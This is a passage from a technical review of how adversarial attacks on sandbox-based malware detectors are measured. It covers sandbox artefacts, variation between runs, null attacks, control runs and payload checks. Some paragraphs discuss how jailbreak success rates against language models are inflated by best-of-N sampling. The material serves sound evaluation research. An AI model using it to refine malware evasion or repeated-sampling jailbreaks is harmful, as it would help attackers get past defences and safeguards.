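where $a_i$ is the number of engines that flagged file $i$. A file with six detections gets about 0.41 instead of 1. This raised the endpoint TPR from 49.5% to 50.6% for the n-gram detector and from 43.5% to 49.2% for the hybrid one. Label noise is probably a minor cause overall, since old and new labels agreed for 97% of the endpoint training samples.

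### What a detector learns from sandbox traces

Traces from one sandbox resemble each other closely, so a detector can learn details of that sandbox as if they were signs of malware. A Chinese web browser, SogouExplorer, appeared in the HABO traces of 9% of samples, all of them malware. It appeared in no VirusTotal traces and in the traces of 0.2% of endpoint samples, all benign. Kaya and colleagues think Tencent had installed the browser in HABO, its sandbox, where malware that infects other programs infected it. They found over 100 such artefacts. Training on both sandboxes hardly helped, and the highest endpoint TPR was 17.5%.

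The researchers also let the detector reject unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them. At a setting that rejected 15% of HABO's own test traces, it rejected 68% of the endpoint malware and 46% of the benign endpoint programs. It still caught only 26% of the remaining malware.

Trace length was also misleading. The HABO-trained detector gave its highest scores to the shortest traces. This worked in HABO, where very short traces usually came from malware, but on endpoints such traces were no more likely to come from malware than longer ones. About a fifth of endpoint traces had fewer than ten actions, and the detector caught 15% of the malware among them, compared with 20% overall.

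Detectors probably learn this false pattern from malware that does little in sandboxes. Kaya and colleagues looked at 30 families that were in both test sets and treated nine as probably evasive because their HABO traces were shorter than their endpoint traces. In HABO, the detector caught 89.8% of the evasive group and 83.0% of the rest. On endpoints, it caught 20.4% and 23.3%, but the groups had only 49 and 120 samples there, so that difference could easily be chance.

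### How common is sandbox-aware malware?

Estimates of how much malware uses evasive techniques vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs and looked for 53 known anti-analysis techniques, meaning code that hinders people or tools examining a program. The share of malware using at least one rose from 32.0% in 2016 to 40.4% in 2020, compared with 8.4% of benign programs. The researchers left out four very common techniques because ordinary programs use them for legitimate reasons.

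The share of malware that avoids sandboxes is smaller than 40%, because many evasive techniques target a human analyst's debugging tools, and a sample can make a check and then carry on as normal. Earlier studies reported figures from 0.03% of samples, for techniques aimed at one particular sandbox, to 81%, for any technique aimed at virtual machines. Kaya and colleagues quote a range of 40% to 80%, citing *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022). That study analysed 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found that evasion rose slightly, by 12%, over the decade.

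A tester can't use any of these percentages to correct a sandbox score. The effect depends on whether the malware recognises the particular sandbox, what the malware does next, and how the detector scores the result. The detector may even do better on malware that does little in the sandbox, as the HABO results show.

### Different verdicts on the same sample

Training on endpoint traces removes the sandbox artefacts, but the detector must then handle traces from a variety of real machines. Kaya and colleagues found that the endpoint-trained detector gave different scores to different first-day traces of the same sample. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of these scores averaged 9.9 points for malware and 5.6 for benign programs. Differences of this size can change the verdict from one machine to the next when a sample is near the threshold.

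Sandbox scores may not hold on real computers partly because attacks fail at different rates in the two settings, as traces of WannaCry, a well-documented ransomware family, suggest. The researchers found no known signs of infection in 2.3% of its endpoint traces and 10.1% of its traces from the HABO sandbox. The endpoint-trained detector gave endpoint traces an average score of 97 when they contained these signs and 52 when they didn't. Benign traces averaged 13, so even failed attacks scored higher on average than ordinary programs.

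To make verdicts more consistent, Kaya and colleagues changed the training objective. The detector first turns each trace $x$ into a vector, $\mathrm{enc}(x)$, and then scores the vector. The researchers took a set $D$ of pairs of traces, each pair from one sample, and added a term that rewards similar vectors:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_0,x_1)\in D} -\cos\big(\mathrm{enc}(x_0), \mathrm{enc}(x_1)\big).$$

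$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the added term is lowest when the detector gives both traces of a sample similar vectors. If the weight $\alpha$ is too large, every trace ends up with the same vector and the detector can't distinguish malware from benign programs. The sandbox-trained detector used about 15,000 pairs, each with one trace from HABO and one from VirusTotal. The endpoint-trained detector used pairs of traces from different users' machines.

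Consistency training and the other remedies together raised the endpoint TPR from 17% to 22% for the sandbox-trained detector and from 49% to 52% for the endpoint-trained one. Consistency training contributed only part of each gain. Matching the families in the sandbox training set to those on endpoints had already brought the first detector to 20.0%, and consistency training raised it to 21.6%. The softer labels had already brought the second to 50.6%, and consistency training raised it to 51.8%. That 1.2-point gain is around five samples in a test set of about 400 malware samples, and the researchers picked the best $\alpha$ by its test results.

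The effect on consistency was clearer, but only for benign programs. Their average standard deviation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, while that of malware stayed the same. Some malware may behave so differently across machines that its traces have little in common for a detector to learn. A defender could also combine the detector's verdicts from several runs without changing the detector.

### Would longer runs help?

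Sandbox time limits probably explain little of the gap. Sandboxes usually stop a program after a few minutes, and 82% of the endpoint traces came from programs that ended within 90 seconds.

Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues studied running time in *Does Every Second Count?* (2021). Over six months from November 2019, they ran 86,000 newly submitted malicious Windows files and 14,000 older benign ones for up to 15 minutes each. They discarded about a tenth of the files because those files did almost nothing. Of the malware that ran properly, over half ended within the first minute and 81% ended before ten minutes.

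They measured behaviour by counting calls to the operating system and recording basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches. The number of calls kept growing for as long as programs ran, but little new code appeared after the first minute. Samples had executed 97% of their 15-minute total of blocks after one minute and 99% after three. Even for samples that ran the full 15 minutes, the first minute covered over 90%. Most later calls came from code that had already run, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another.

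Küchler and colleagues trained a classifier on the calls from 6,000 malware samples and 1,500 benign programs that had run for at least five minutes. Its AUC was 0.968 with the first minute of data, 0.967 with two minutes, 0.965 with five and 0.966 with ten. With the second, third, fourth or fifth minute alone, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.914. They recommend two minutes for most classification work, with extra time if the sandbox slows programs down. Their sandbox made programs 1.4 to 3.7 times slower.

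This is good evidence about one sandbox, but the plateau doesn't mean the runs captured everything a sample can do. On average, they covered only about a fifth of the code the researchers found in the samples' memory. Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, looked for particular programs to inject its code into, found none in the sandbox and quit. Installing one of those programs might have exposed more of its behavior, but running it for an hour would have made no difference.

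Some behaviour takes longer than two minutes to appear. About 3% of the malware paused for more than three minutes in total. Küchler and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which samples ran for an hour and contacted only 23.6% of their network addresses in the first five minutes. The Kinsing miner described above took 270 seconds to start mining. Two minutes is a reasonable default for classifying files, but a tester who needs to see a particular malicious function should first find out how long the original takes to perform it.

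Repeat runs seem uncommon in industry. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless program that contacted their server whenever a sandbox ran it. Of the 32 sandboxes that ran it, only five ran it again over the following month.

### Repeatable tests and varied machines

A tester can remove much of the variation between runs by controlling the environment. Restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine before each run resets its files, settings and installed software, though thread timing and replies from remote servers can still vary. An emulator, which imitates a computer's hardware in software, can produce the same trace from the same file every time if it also fixes the clock, the order of threads and the network replies.

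Küchler and colleagues used a related method, in which an emulator recorded each run once and then replayed the identical execution while slower tools examined it. This is useful for studying one run in detail, but it can't show what the sample would have done in another run. A tester also can't use a recording of the original file to test a modified one, because the modified file has different code and needs its own run.

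This kind of control lets other researchers check the result, and if the verdict changes after a modification, the tester knows that the modification caused it. On varied machines, the cause could be a different version of Windows or a server that was down.

The weakness is that repetition removes only random error. Let $d_i(s)$ be the per-run detection probability of sample $i$ in sandbox $s$, and let $\bar d_i$ be its average over the endpoints where the detector will be used. If a tester estimates $\bar d_i$ by the share $\hat d_i$ of $n$ independent sandbox runs that the detector flags, the expected squared error is

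$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat d_i - \bar d_i)^2\big] = \frac{d_i(s)\,(1-d_i(s))}{n} + \big(d_i(s) - \bar d_i\big)^2.$$

More runs shrink the first term, and a fully deterministic emulator makes it zero, but neither affects the second. In the earlier example, a sample attacks only on an old version of Windows, which half of all machines have. On an emulator with that version, the verdict is "malicious" every time, so the tester estimates a detection rate of 100%. The true rate is 50%, and more runs would not reveal the error.

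Sandbox scores can rank detectors in the wrong order. Kaya and colleagues ranked over 100 versions of each detector by their true positive rate (TPR) in each sandbox and on endpoints. For n-gram versions trained on VirusTotal traces, the VirusTotal ranking had a correlation of −0.46 with the endpoint ranking, so versions that did better in that sandbox tended to do worse on endpoints. The ranking from HABO, which these versions had not trained on, had a correlation of 0.39 with the endpoint ranking. In five of six comparisons, the sandbox that the detector had not trained on better predicted the endpoint ranking.

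How a sandbox is set up can matter as much as how often the tester uses it. Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues (*SoK*, 2024) ran 1,471 samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes for up to two minutes each. One was a default installation of Cuckoo, a free sandbox popular with researchers. The other was a commercial product that they had filled with ordinary software, 280 fake documents and simulated mouse and keyboard activity. The prepared sandbox revealed 1.6 times as much of the expected file activity, 4.5 times as much network activity and 11.3 times as much process activity. For the AgentTesla family, 47.5% of samples produced malicious network traffic in the prepared sandbox and none did in the default one. The two products also monitor programs differently, so the preparation may not explain the whole difference. Even in the prepared sandbox, 72% of the samples from another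 family, BlackNET, crashed.

A reasonable compromise is to run both the original and the modified file on a fixed set of deliberately different machines, each with its own snapshot. Other researchers can repeat such a test, and it reveals some of the variation that a single sandbox would miss. But a few machines chosen by a tester are not a random sample of users' computers, and the poor results from training on two sandboxes suggest that a little variety may not help much.

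### What an attack success rate from one sandbox describes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally detected samples that evade the detector after modification, so a change of environment affects both which samples are counted and how many of them evade detection.

Kaya and colleagues' figures suggest that, of 1,000 malware samples with the mix of families found on endpoints, a sandbox-trained detector would catch about 630 in the sandbox and about 170 in single runs on endpoints. If 189 of the 630 evade it in the sandbox after modification, the ASR is 30%. But at least 460 of the 630 would have gone undetected on endpoints without modification, so the attacker gains nothing by evading the detector in the sandbox with those samples. If the ASR were also 30% on endpoints, the detector would stop about 119 of the 1,000 samples there, or 12%, whereas a defender who saw only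 the ASR might conclude that it stops 70% of modified malware.

The endpoint ASR could well be different, and it isn't obvious whether it would be higher or lower. Endpoint traces that differ more from sandbox traces tend to get lower scores, which puts them closer to the threshold and should make evasion easier. But the few samples that the detector catches on endpoints may be the most blatant, which would be harder to disguise.

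Spurious features can also distort the attack success rate. If a detector has learned to treat short traces as malicious, a modification that breaks the program may produce a short trace and a "malicious" verdict, which the tester will count as a failed attack on the detector. A modification that only lengthens the trace may count as a success, although trace length would be a poor indicator of malware on an endpoint.

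Kaya and colleagues did not study adversarial attacks, and their endpoint data can't show whether attack success rates (ASRs) measured in a sandbox hold on real computers. They offer to test other researchers' detectors on the data, which would give a better estimate of the detection rate on unmodified malware. Measuring ASR on endpoints, however, would require running the modified files on realistic machines, and Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than 10% of the original programs in public sources.

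The results of published robustness tests therefore apply mostly to the sandbox used. Digregorio and colleagues, for example, ran each original and modified sample five times in Cuckoo, and they acknowledge that its settings can't cover every scenario, so some software shows limited behaviour there. Five runs can reveal variation within that sandbox but not how the same files would behave elsewhere. Readers often can't tell what kind of sandbox a result applies to, because fewer than 40% of the 84 sandbox papers that Alrawi and colleagues reviewed documented settings such as the software environment, the running time and the number of runs.

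## How can a single run distort a reported attack success rate?

A tester who runs each modified sample only once can still get a fair estimate of the average. Suppose the tester runs $N$ modified samples once each in the same sandbox, and $V'_{i1}$ is the verdict on sample $i$. The detector calls that run benign with probability $p_i$, the sample's per-run evasion probability, so the expected share of benign verdicts is

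$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-V'_{i1})\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

This is the average per-run evasion probability in that sandbox, so the estimate is unbiased. More runs per sample would make it more precise but would not change its expected value. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which examines tests of AI agents, likewise uses the average over several runs of each task to estimate the success rate on a single attempt. Kaya and colleagues drew one random trace per sample and averaged 100 such draws, which only reduced the noise.

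The estimate is unbiased only if the tester did not use the run's outcome to design the modification, choose the sample, or decide whether to run the sample again. The estimate is also an average across samples. A sample that evades in 20% of its runs will look resistant in a single run 80% of the time, so one run can't sort individual samples into those that evade and those that don't.

### Scoring an attack on the trace it was fitted to

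An attacker can alter a recorded trace until the detector classifies it as benign, then modify the file to match. If the tester scores the altered recording, the attack succeeds by construction. In a new run of the real file, it succeeds only with probability $p_i$. In one set of tests by Digregorio and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 97% of altered recordings, but in only 57% of new runs when the attacker had fitted it to one trace and 75% when the attacker had fitted it to several. Some of that drop came from limits on what the attacker could add to a real file.

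Testers can make the same mistake with real runs. Suppose an attacker makes ten versions of a file, each of which evades detection in 30% of its runs. The tester runs each version once and reports a success if any of them evades. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, but the version the tester picks will evade in only 30% of later runs. The tester therefore needs new runs of that version to measure its evasion rate.

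Static detectors normally avoid this problem because they give the same file the same verdict on every scan. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on three static Windows detectors, uses the detectors' scores to guide its search. The last score in a successful search is also the score the finished file would get in a new scan.

### Malware that passes without an attack

If a tester runs each original sample only once to check that the detector flags it, the detector will miss some samples on the next run even if nobody has changed them.

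A null attack, which leaves the file unchanged, shows the size of the error. Suppose the detector flags each original file in 90% of runs. The tester runs each file once, keeps those that the detector flags, applies the null attack and runs them again. The detector calls 10% of them benign, so the tester reports an attack success rate of 10% when it should be 0%.

Detection rates usually differ between samples. If runs are independent, the expected ASR of the null attack is

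$$\text{ASR}_{\text{null}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_i(1-d_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_i]},$$

where $d_i$ is the per-run detection probability of original $i$, and the averages are over all the malware that the tester started with. The numerator is the chance that the detector flags the first run and passes the second. The denominator is the chance that it flags the first.

Two collections with the same average detection rate can therefore give different ASRs. Suppose the detector flags 80% of samples in every run and the other 20% in half of their runs. The average detection rate is again 90%, but the null attack has an ASR of 5.6%, because the verdict on most samples never changes.

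A tester could keep only the originals that the detector flags in each of five runs, as Digregorio and colleagues did in one experiment. In the mixed collection, this screening lowers the ASR of the null attack from 5.6% to 0.4%, because few of the unstable samples pass. It has no effect in the collection where every sample has a 90% detection probability, because the samples that pass are no different from the rest, and 10% of them still evade detection in the next run.

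Strict screening may also make the ASR too low for malware that the detector catches less reliably, because the remaining samples tend to be those that the detector is surest of, which are harder to disguise. Screening is still useful for checking whether borderline samples explain a result. *PhantomCall* repeated its analysis on originals that the detector had scored at 0.95 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The ASR remained between 84.5% and 100%, so borderline samples were not the reason for its high success rates.

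Control runs, which are repeat runs of the unmodified samples, measure how often samples evade detection without an attack. If the detector passes 10% of control runs and 30% of runs of the modified samples, the modification raised the evasion rate by 20 percentage points. This is a net effect, because the modification may have helped more than 20% of samples evade detection while making others easier to detect.

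Another kind of control is to make a trivial change to the file. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) submitted 100 malicious Android apps to the engines on VirusTotal, along with copies signed with a new certificate, which changes a file's hash but not its code. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the originals, 22% flagged the re-signed copies and 13% flagged the apps after the full attack. Re-signing alone therefore accounted for 5 of the 14 percentage points lost and, for the Joker family, 9 of the 15 lost detections. Rescanning the untouched apps would help to separate the effect of the new hash from the ordinary verdict changes that Zhu and colleagues recorded on VirusTotal.

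### Any run, the average run and every run

Running each modified sample several times inflates the ASR if the tester counts a success whenever any run evades. With five runs per sample and a 90% detection rate, the null attack has an ASR of $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. In general, a sample with per-run evasion probability $p_i$ evades in at least one of $k$ independent runs with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$, and in all of them with probability $p_i^k$. For any sample that sometimes evades, the first probability approaches 100% as the tester adds runs.

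The same problem has distorted comparisons of attacks on language models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One had a reported success rate of 89%, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the other had a rate of 31%, based on a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

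Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a null attack, in which they sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had a success rate of 88%. The two studies judged responses differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

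Even when testers count every run equally, the average can hide large differences in risk. In one of Digregorio and colleagues' tests, 455 of 800 runs (57%) evaded detection. The table shows three ways an average of 57% could arise.

| Evasion probabilities of the samples | Average run | All five runs evade | At least one of five evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample evades in 57% of runs, independently | 57% | 6% | 98.5% |
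| Probabilities are spread widely between 0 and 1 | 57% | 23% | 88% |
| 57% of samples always evade and the rest never do | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A defender might respond differently in each case. In the last row, the detector has a fixed blind spot, and the defender could study the samples that always evade it. In the first row, no sample is more likely to evade than any other, and the detector eventually catches nearly all of them.

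The relevant column depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose an attacker sends one file to five machines and the runs are independent. If the attacker only needs to get into one machine, at least one run must evade detection, which has a 98.5% chance in the first row. If a single alarm would lead the defender to block the file everywhere, all five runs must evade detection, which has a 6% chance. The average gives the expected share of machines on which the file evades detection. Runs on real machines may not be independent, and repeated runs in one sandbox can't show whether they are.

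The middle row uses a beta distribution, a flexible way to describe probabilities that vary between samples. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, here 1.14 and 0.86. The chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is then

$$1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits this distribution to a few attempts per harmful request in order to predict the success rate over many more. Malware testers could do the same, but the prediction depends heavily on the samples with the lowest evasion probabilities. Five runs can't distinguish a sample that never evades from one that evades in 1% of its runs. Over 500 runs, the second would almost certainly evade at least once.

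For a number of runs that the tester has actually carried out, no such distribution is necessary. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents in jobs such as customer service, gives unbiased estimates for both measures. If a sample evades in $c$ of $n$ runs, they are

$$\widehat{\text{any}}_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{every}}_k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

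The tester averages these values over all the samples. The formulas are based on every possible group of $k$ runs among the $n$, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for the first formula. If four of ten runs evade, at least one run evades in 100 of the 120 possible groups of three, or 83%, and all three evade in four groups, or 3%. Putting the observed rate of 40% into $1-(1-p)^3$ would instead give 78% for at least one evasion. This shortcut gives too low a result on average, because an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the result more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

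Some language model developers already publish both kinds of figure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which any attempt did. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a successful attempt in most scenarios. Either figure alone would have been a poor measure of the model's weaknesses.

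### Runs in which the malware did nothing

If the tester counts crashed or idle runs as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) includes attacks that would have done no harm. The table shows an example with 100 runs of modified malware. The payload is the part of the program that carries out the malicious function.

| | Verdict "benign" | Verdict "malicious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload works | 28 | 42 | 70 |
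| Payload fails | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The attack success rate per run is 55%, but the malware both evades detection and works in only 28% of runs. In nearly half of the apparent successes, the malware fails.

A tester can correct the 55% ASR for runs in which the payload fails by multiplying it by the share of benign runs in which the payload works. That share is 28 of 55, or 51%, so the corrected ASR is 28%. Using the payload's 70% success rate across all runs instead would give 38.5%, which is too high because the overall rate includes the malicious runs, and the payload works in 42 of those 45, or 93%.

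If the tester knows only the two totals, the true rate of working evasions could be anywhere in a wide range. Let $a$ be the share of runs with a benign verdict and $b$ the share in which the payload works. The share with both, $w$, must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \le w \le \min(a,\, b).$$

With 55% and 70%, the answer lies between 25% and 55%. For a behavioural detector, it is probably in the lower part of that range, because the detector looks for the malicious actions, as the WannaCry scores described earlier suggest.

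Scano and colleagues published adjusted ASRs of this kind, multiplying each attack's raw ASR by the share of modified apps that passed a functionality test, measured on a random subset of 50 apps. For AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack, this reduced the ASR against one detector from 84% to 48%. About 56% of its apps passed the test, so based on those two rates alone, the share that both evaded the detector and still worked could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. For their own attack, with a raw ASR of 94% and a pass rate of 92%, the range is only 86% to 92%. Multiplication therefore introduces little error when nearly all the modified apps work.

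The detectors in that comparison are static, so an app's verdict does not depend on whether a particular run fails. Evasion and failure could still be related across apps. For instance, an app with many changes may be more likely both to evade the detector and to break, in which case the adjusted ASR would be too high.

With a static detector, the tester can avoid this problem by testing the functionality of only the samples that evade. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) and *PhantomCall* both do this and report a semantics preservation rate (SPR), the share of evading samples that the tester judges to behave like their originals. Multiplying the ASR by the SPR gives the share of flagged malware that evades and still appears to behave as before. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an earlier attack called MMO had an ASR of 52.3% against one detector and an SPR of 49.4%, so this share was only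 about 26%.

That method doesn't work for a behavioural detector if the tester checks functionality in a separate run. Suppose every modified sample has the probabilities in the table above. The tester reruns the samples that evaded detection in one run to see whether they work. The payload works in 70% of the new runs, and the tester again calculates 38.5%. Both observations are accurate, but they come from different runs, and an attack succeeds only if the sample evades detection and its payload works in the same run.

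*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) separates the two measurements even further. It tests each type of modification on benign programs in a sandbox before using it on malware, and does not check the finished malware samples. Testing on benign programs avoids interference from malware that evades sandboxes. The test can identify modifications that often damage files, but the results can't be combined with the verdicts on the malware to give a rate of working evasions.

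### How single runs can understate an attack

The errors so far tend to make an attack look more successful than it is. Single runs can also make it look less successful, most obviously when a tester mistakes ordinary variation for damage. If a sample's payload works in 70% of runs both before and after modification, the modification has done no harm. But a tester who runs each modified sample once and expects the payload to work every time will conclude that about 30% of the samples are broken, even though each of them would work in most other runs.

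Comparing one run of the original with one run of the modified version can be just as misleading. In Scano and colleagues' test, a modified app fails if it doesn't call every monitored function that the original called. Suppose ten of these calls are optional, and the app makes each one in 90% of its runs, independently of the others. The chance that a given call appears in the original's run but not in the modified version's is $0.9 \times 0.1$, or 9%. A modified app whose behavior was fully preserved would then fail the test $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or 61%, of the time. Scano and colleagues reduced this variation by interacting with both versions in the same systematic order, and 46 of their 50 apps passed.

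They also examined the four failures. Two apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, which was in effect a control for the functionality test. In the other two, the monitoring tool could not reconstruct all the calls. The researchers therefore regard all four failures as unrelated to their attack. That is fair for the second pair, but the first pair would also break for an attacker who has to rebuild an app to modify it.

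*PhantomCall* shows how much can depend on one run. It ran each original twice and the modified version once, and compared only samples whose originals made at least 20 system calls in both runs. Of 1,706 evading samples, 147 failed the test, including 83 whose modified version made fewer than 20 calls. If modified files that still worked fell below 20 calls in 5% of their runs, chance alone would produce about 85 such failures. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the study found that real damage was the most common cause of failure for two of its three detectors. Running the 83 files again would help show how many were broken.

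Digregorio and colleagues ran each version five times and found that 89% of the modified samples kept their original behaviour. They call this a lower bound, since some of the remaining 11% may have differed only by chance. An earlier study, *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), reported that all 18,000 of its modified samples passed a stricter test that required the original calls to appear in the same order with the same return values. Given how often unmodified malware varies between runs, it is surprising that none failed by chance.

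An imperfect functionality test can also err in either direction, depending on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the errors of an automated judge of language model responses, and it applies here too. Let $a$ be the true share of evading samples that still work, $s$ the chance that a working sample passes the test, and $f$ the chance that a broken one does. The expected share that passes is

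$$sa + f(1-a).$$

Suppose $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 20%. The test then gives a rate of 87.5% for an attack that preserves 90% of samples, and 57.5% for one that preserves 50%. This understates the first rate, overstates the second, and shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 30. If $s$ and $f$ also differ between the two attacks, the test could even rank them in the wrong order.

Tests can also understate the threat by using a weak attacker. If the attacker sees only one trace of each original sample, the modification may fail whenever the malware takes another path. A low ASR in new runs then shows only that the detector resists that attacker. An attacker with several traces may do better. The difference between 57% and 75% in Digregorio and colleagues' tests suggests this, although the two sets of samples weren't identical.

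### How to remove the errors

A tester can avoid most of these errors without many runs. The tester should finish modifying the file, then run it again and calculate the ASR from the new runs only, leaving out any run used to design the attack or choose between versions of the file. To avoid underestimating the threat, the tester can also include an attacker who has several traces of each original, and score that attack on new runs too.

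Control runs of the original files measure how often malware evades the detector without an attack. They need the same sandbox, settings and number of runs per sample as the modified files. The tester should alternate between original and modified files, so that if a remote server shuts down halfway through the test, it affects both groups. The runs used to select the originals can't serve as controls, because files were selected only if the detector flagged them in those runs.

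If the tester counts a success whenever any run evades detection, the same rule has to apply to the controls. In the earlier example, the null attack had an ASR of 41% over five runs, so a modified group with an ASR of 45% would be only slightly above it. Testers should report the number of runs beside any such figure, preferably with the average ASR per run and the percentage of samples that evade detection in every run.

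For a behavioural detector, the tester needs to record both the verdict and whether the payload worked, and both must come from the same run. Suppose the payloads of the unmodified samples from the earlier table also fail in 30 of 100 control runs. The detector calls 27 of those 30 runs benign, and five of the 70 runs in which the payload works.

| | Original | Modified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
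| Benign verdicts | 32% | 55% | 23 points |
| Payload works | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Working evasions | 5% | 28% | 23 points |

The modification did not damage the payload, and it raised the rate of working evasions from 5% to 28%. The raw attack success rate of 55% made the attack look far more successful, mainly because the malware often did nothing, with or without the modification. If the payload had worked in only 40% of the modified runs, comparison with the control would have revealed the damage.

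Rerunning a modified file that seems broken can help, but the tester should rerun the files that seemed to work the same number of times. Repeating only the failures until the payload works would replace one bias with another, because a single success would count a file as working no matter how often it had failed. The original files also need the same number of runs, to show how often an undamaged file fails.

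## What happens to reported success when modified malware is run again?

An attack that evades detection on a recorded trace may fail when the modified file runs, because the program may behave differently than it did in the recording. Digregorio and colleagues have published the most detailed evidence on how often modified files still evade detection when they are run.

### How the test worked

The researchers ran each malware sample five times in the Cuckoo sandbox, modified it, and ran the modified version five more times. Each run lasted up to 300 seconds on one of 35 Windows 7 virtual machines. The researchers replaced Cuckoo's random simulated mouse and keyboard activity with fixed actions, such as clicking buttons, so the simulated user added little variation. They took the samples from a public collection, kept those that the target detector flagged, and dropped any with fewer than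 15 recorded calls.

They tried two attacks, both of which only add calls, because removing or changing a program's own calls could break it. For the single-trace attack, they fitted the additions to a sample's longest recorded trace. For the multi-trace attack, they looked for additions that would work on all of the sample's recorded traces at once. In the main test, the attacker had full access to the detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls.

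Digregorio and colleagues counted success by run, dividing the number of benign verdicts by the number of runs.

They also ran a feature-space test on 2,708 samples from the same collection, altering the recorded traces and feeding them directly to the detector. The table compares the results. The limit is the number of added calls as a percentage of the original trace's length, and a dash means they reported no result.

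| Limit on added calls | Altered recordings | New runs, single-trace attack | New runs, multi-trace attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 59.9% (249 of 416) | 87.0% (629 of 723) |
| 20% | 97.4% | 56.9% (455 of 800) | 74.7% (837 of 1,120) |
| 50% | 98.4% | – | – |
| 70% | 98.6% | – | – |
| 120% | – | 57.0% (806 of 1,414) | 64.8% (1,018 of 1,571) |

At the 20% limit, the single-trace attack's success rate was about 40 percentage points lower in new runs than on altered recordings, and the multi-trace attack's was 23 points lower.

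A looser limit slightly raised the success rate on recordings but not in new runs, and for the multi-trace attack the rate fell from 87.0% to 64.8%. Digregorio and colleagues think attacks with many additions are more fragile because a change in the program's behaviour can move the added calls to places where they no longer affect the verdict.

The mix of files may also explain the fall. The number of runs grew as the limit loosened, so each looser limit brought in new files, and these may have been harder to disguise. If the files in the 5% test had kept their 87.0% success rate at the 20% limit, a 52% success rate in the other 397 runs would have brought the overall rate down to 74.7%.

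### How much of the gap comes from variation between runs?

The 40-point gap doesn't measure the effect of run-to-run variation alone. An attacker who edits a recording can insert calls that the real program can't make. In the tests on real files, the researchers could add a call only if the program already imported the function, Cuckoo recorded calls to it, and adding the call was safe. The modification may also fail to produce the planned calls, even if the program otherwise repeats its recorded behaviour.

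The two tests also used different samples. At five runs per file, the 800 runs of the single-trace attack came from about 160 files, compared with 2,708 in the feature-space test. The growth in the number of runs suggests that a file entered the test with new runs only if the attack had found additions that worked on its recordings. If so, files for which the attack found none counted as failures in the feature-space test but were left out of the test with new runs. The 56.9% would then be the success rate among only the files for which the attack had found such additions, and the rate among all the malware that the detector originally flagged would be lower.

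If every file in the test already had a solution on its recordings, a shortage of usable calls would mostly have reduced the number of files tested, not the success rate among them. More of the gap would then come from variation between runs or from modifications that did not work as planned.

The multi-trace attack did better, which also suggests that variation matters, since the attacker gained by preparing for several behaviours. But the two attacks mostly found solutions for different files. At the 120% limit, only about 15% of the samples for which at least one attack found a solution were common to both. The files that suited the multi-trace attack had traces about 25% shorter on average, and a shorter trace may leave less room for variation.

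The researchers could separate these causes with the traces they already have, by applying both attacks to the same files and checking whether evasion fails mainly in runs that differ from the recordings. If it fails just as often in runs that closely match them, the modification is probably the cause. The published results are totals over all files, so readers can't make this comparison.

The main test also has no published control. Digregorio and colleagues ran every original file five times, but they don't report how many of those runs the detector classified as benign. Some of the 56.9% may therefore have occurred without any attack.

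A second useful control would be to run files with calls added at random. On recordings, random additions fooled the detector 26.7% of the time at the 20% limit and 70.2% at the 70% limit. The researchers did not run files with random additions, so it is unclear how much of the 57.0% success rate at the 120% limit depended on choosing the calls carefully.

### The "up to 99%" result

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 99% both on recordings and in new runs, but the figure for new runs is based on far less data. The highest rate on recordings was 99.25%, from a set of 2,000 malware samples. The highest rate in new runs was 72 of 73, or 98.6%.

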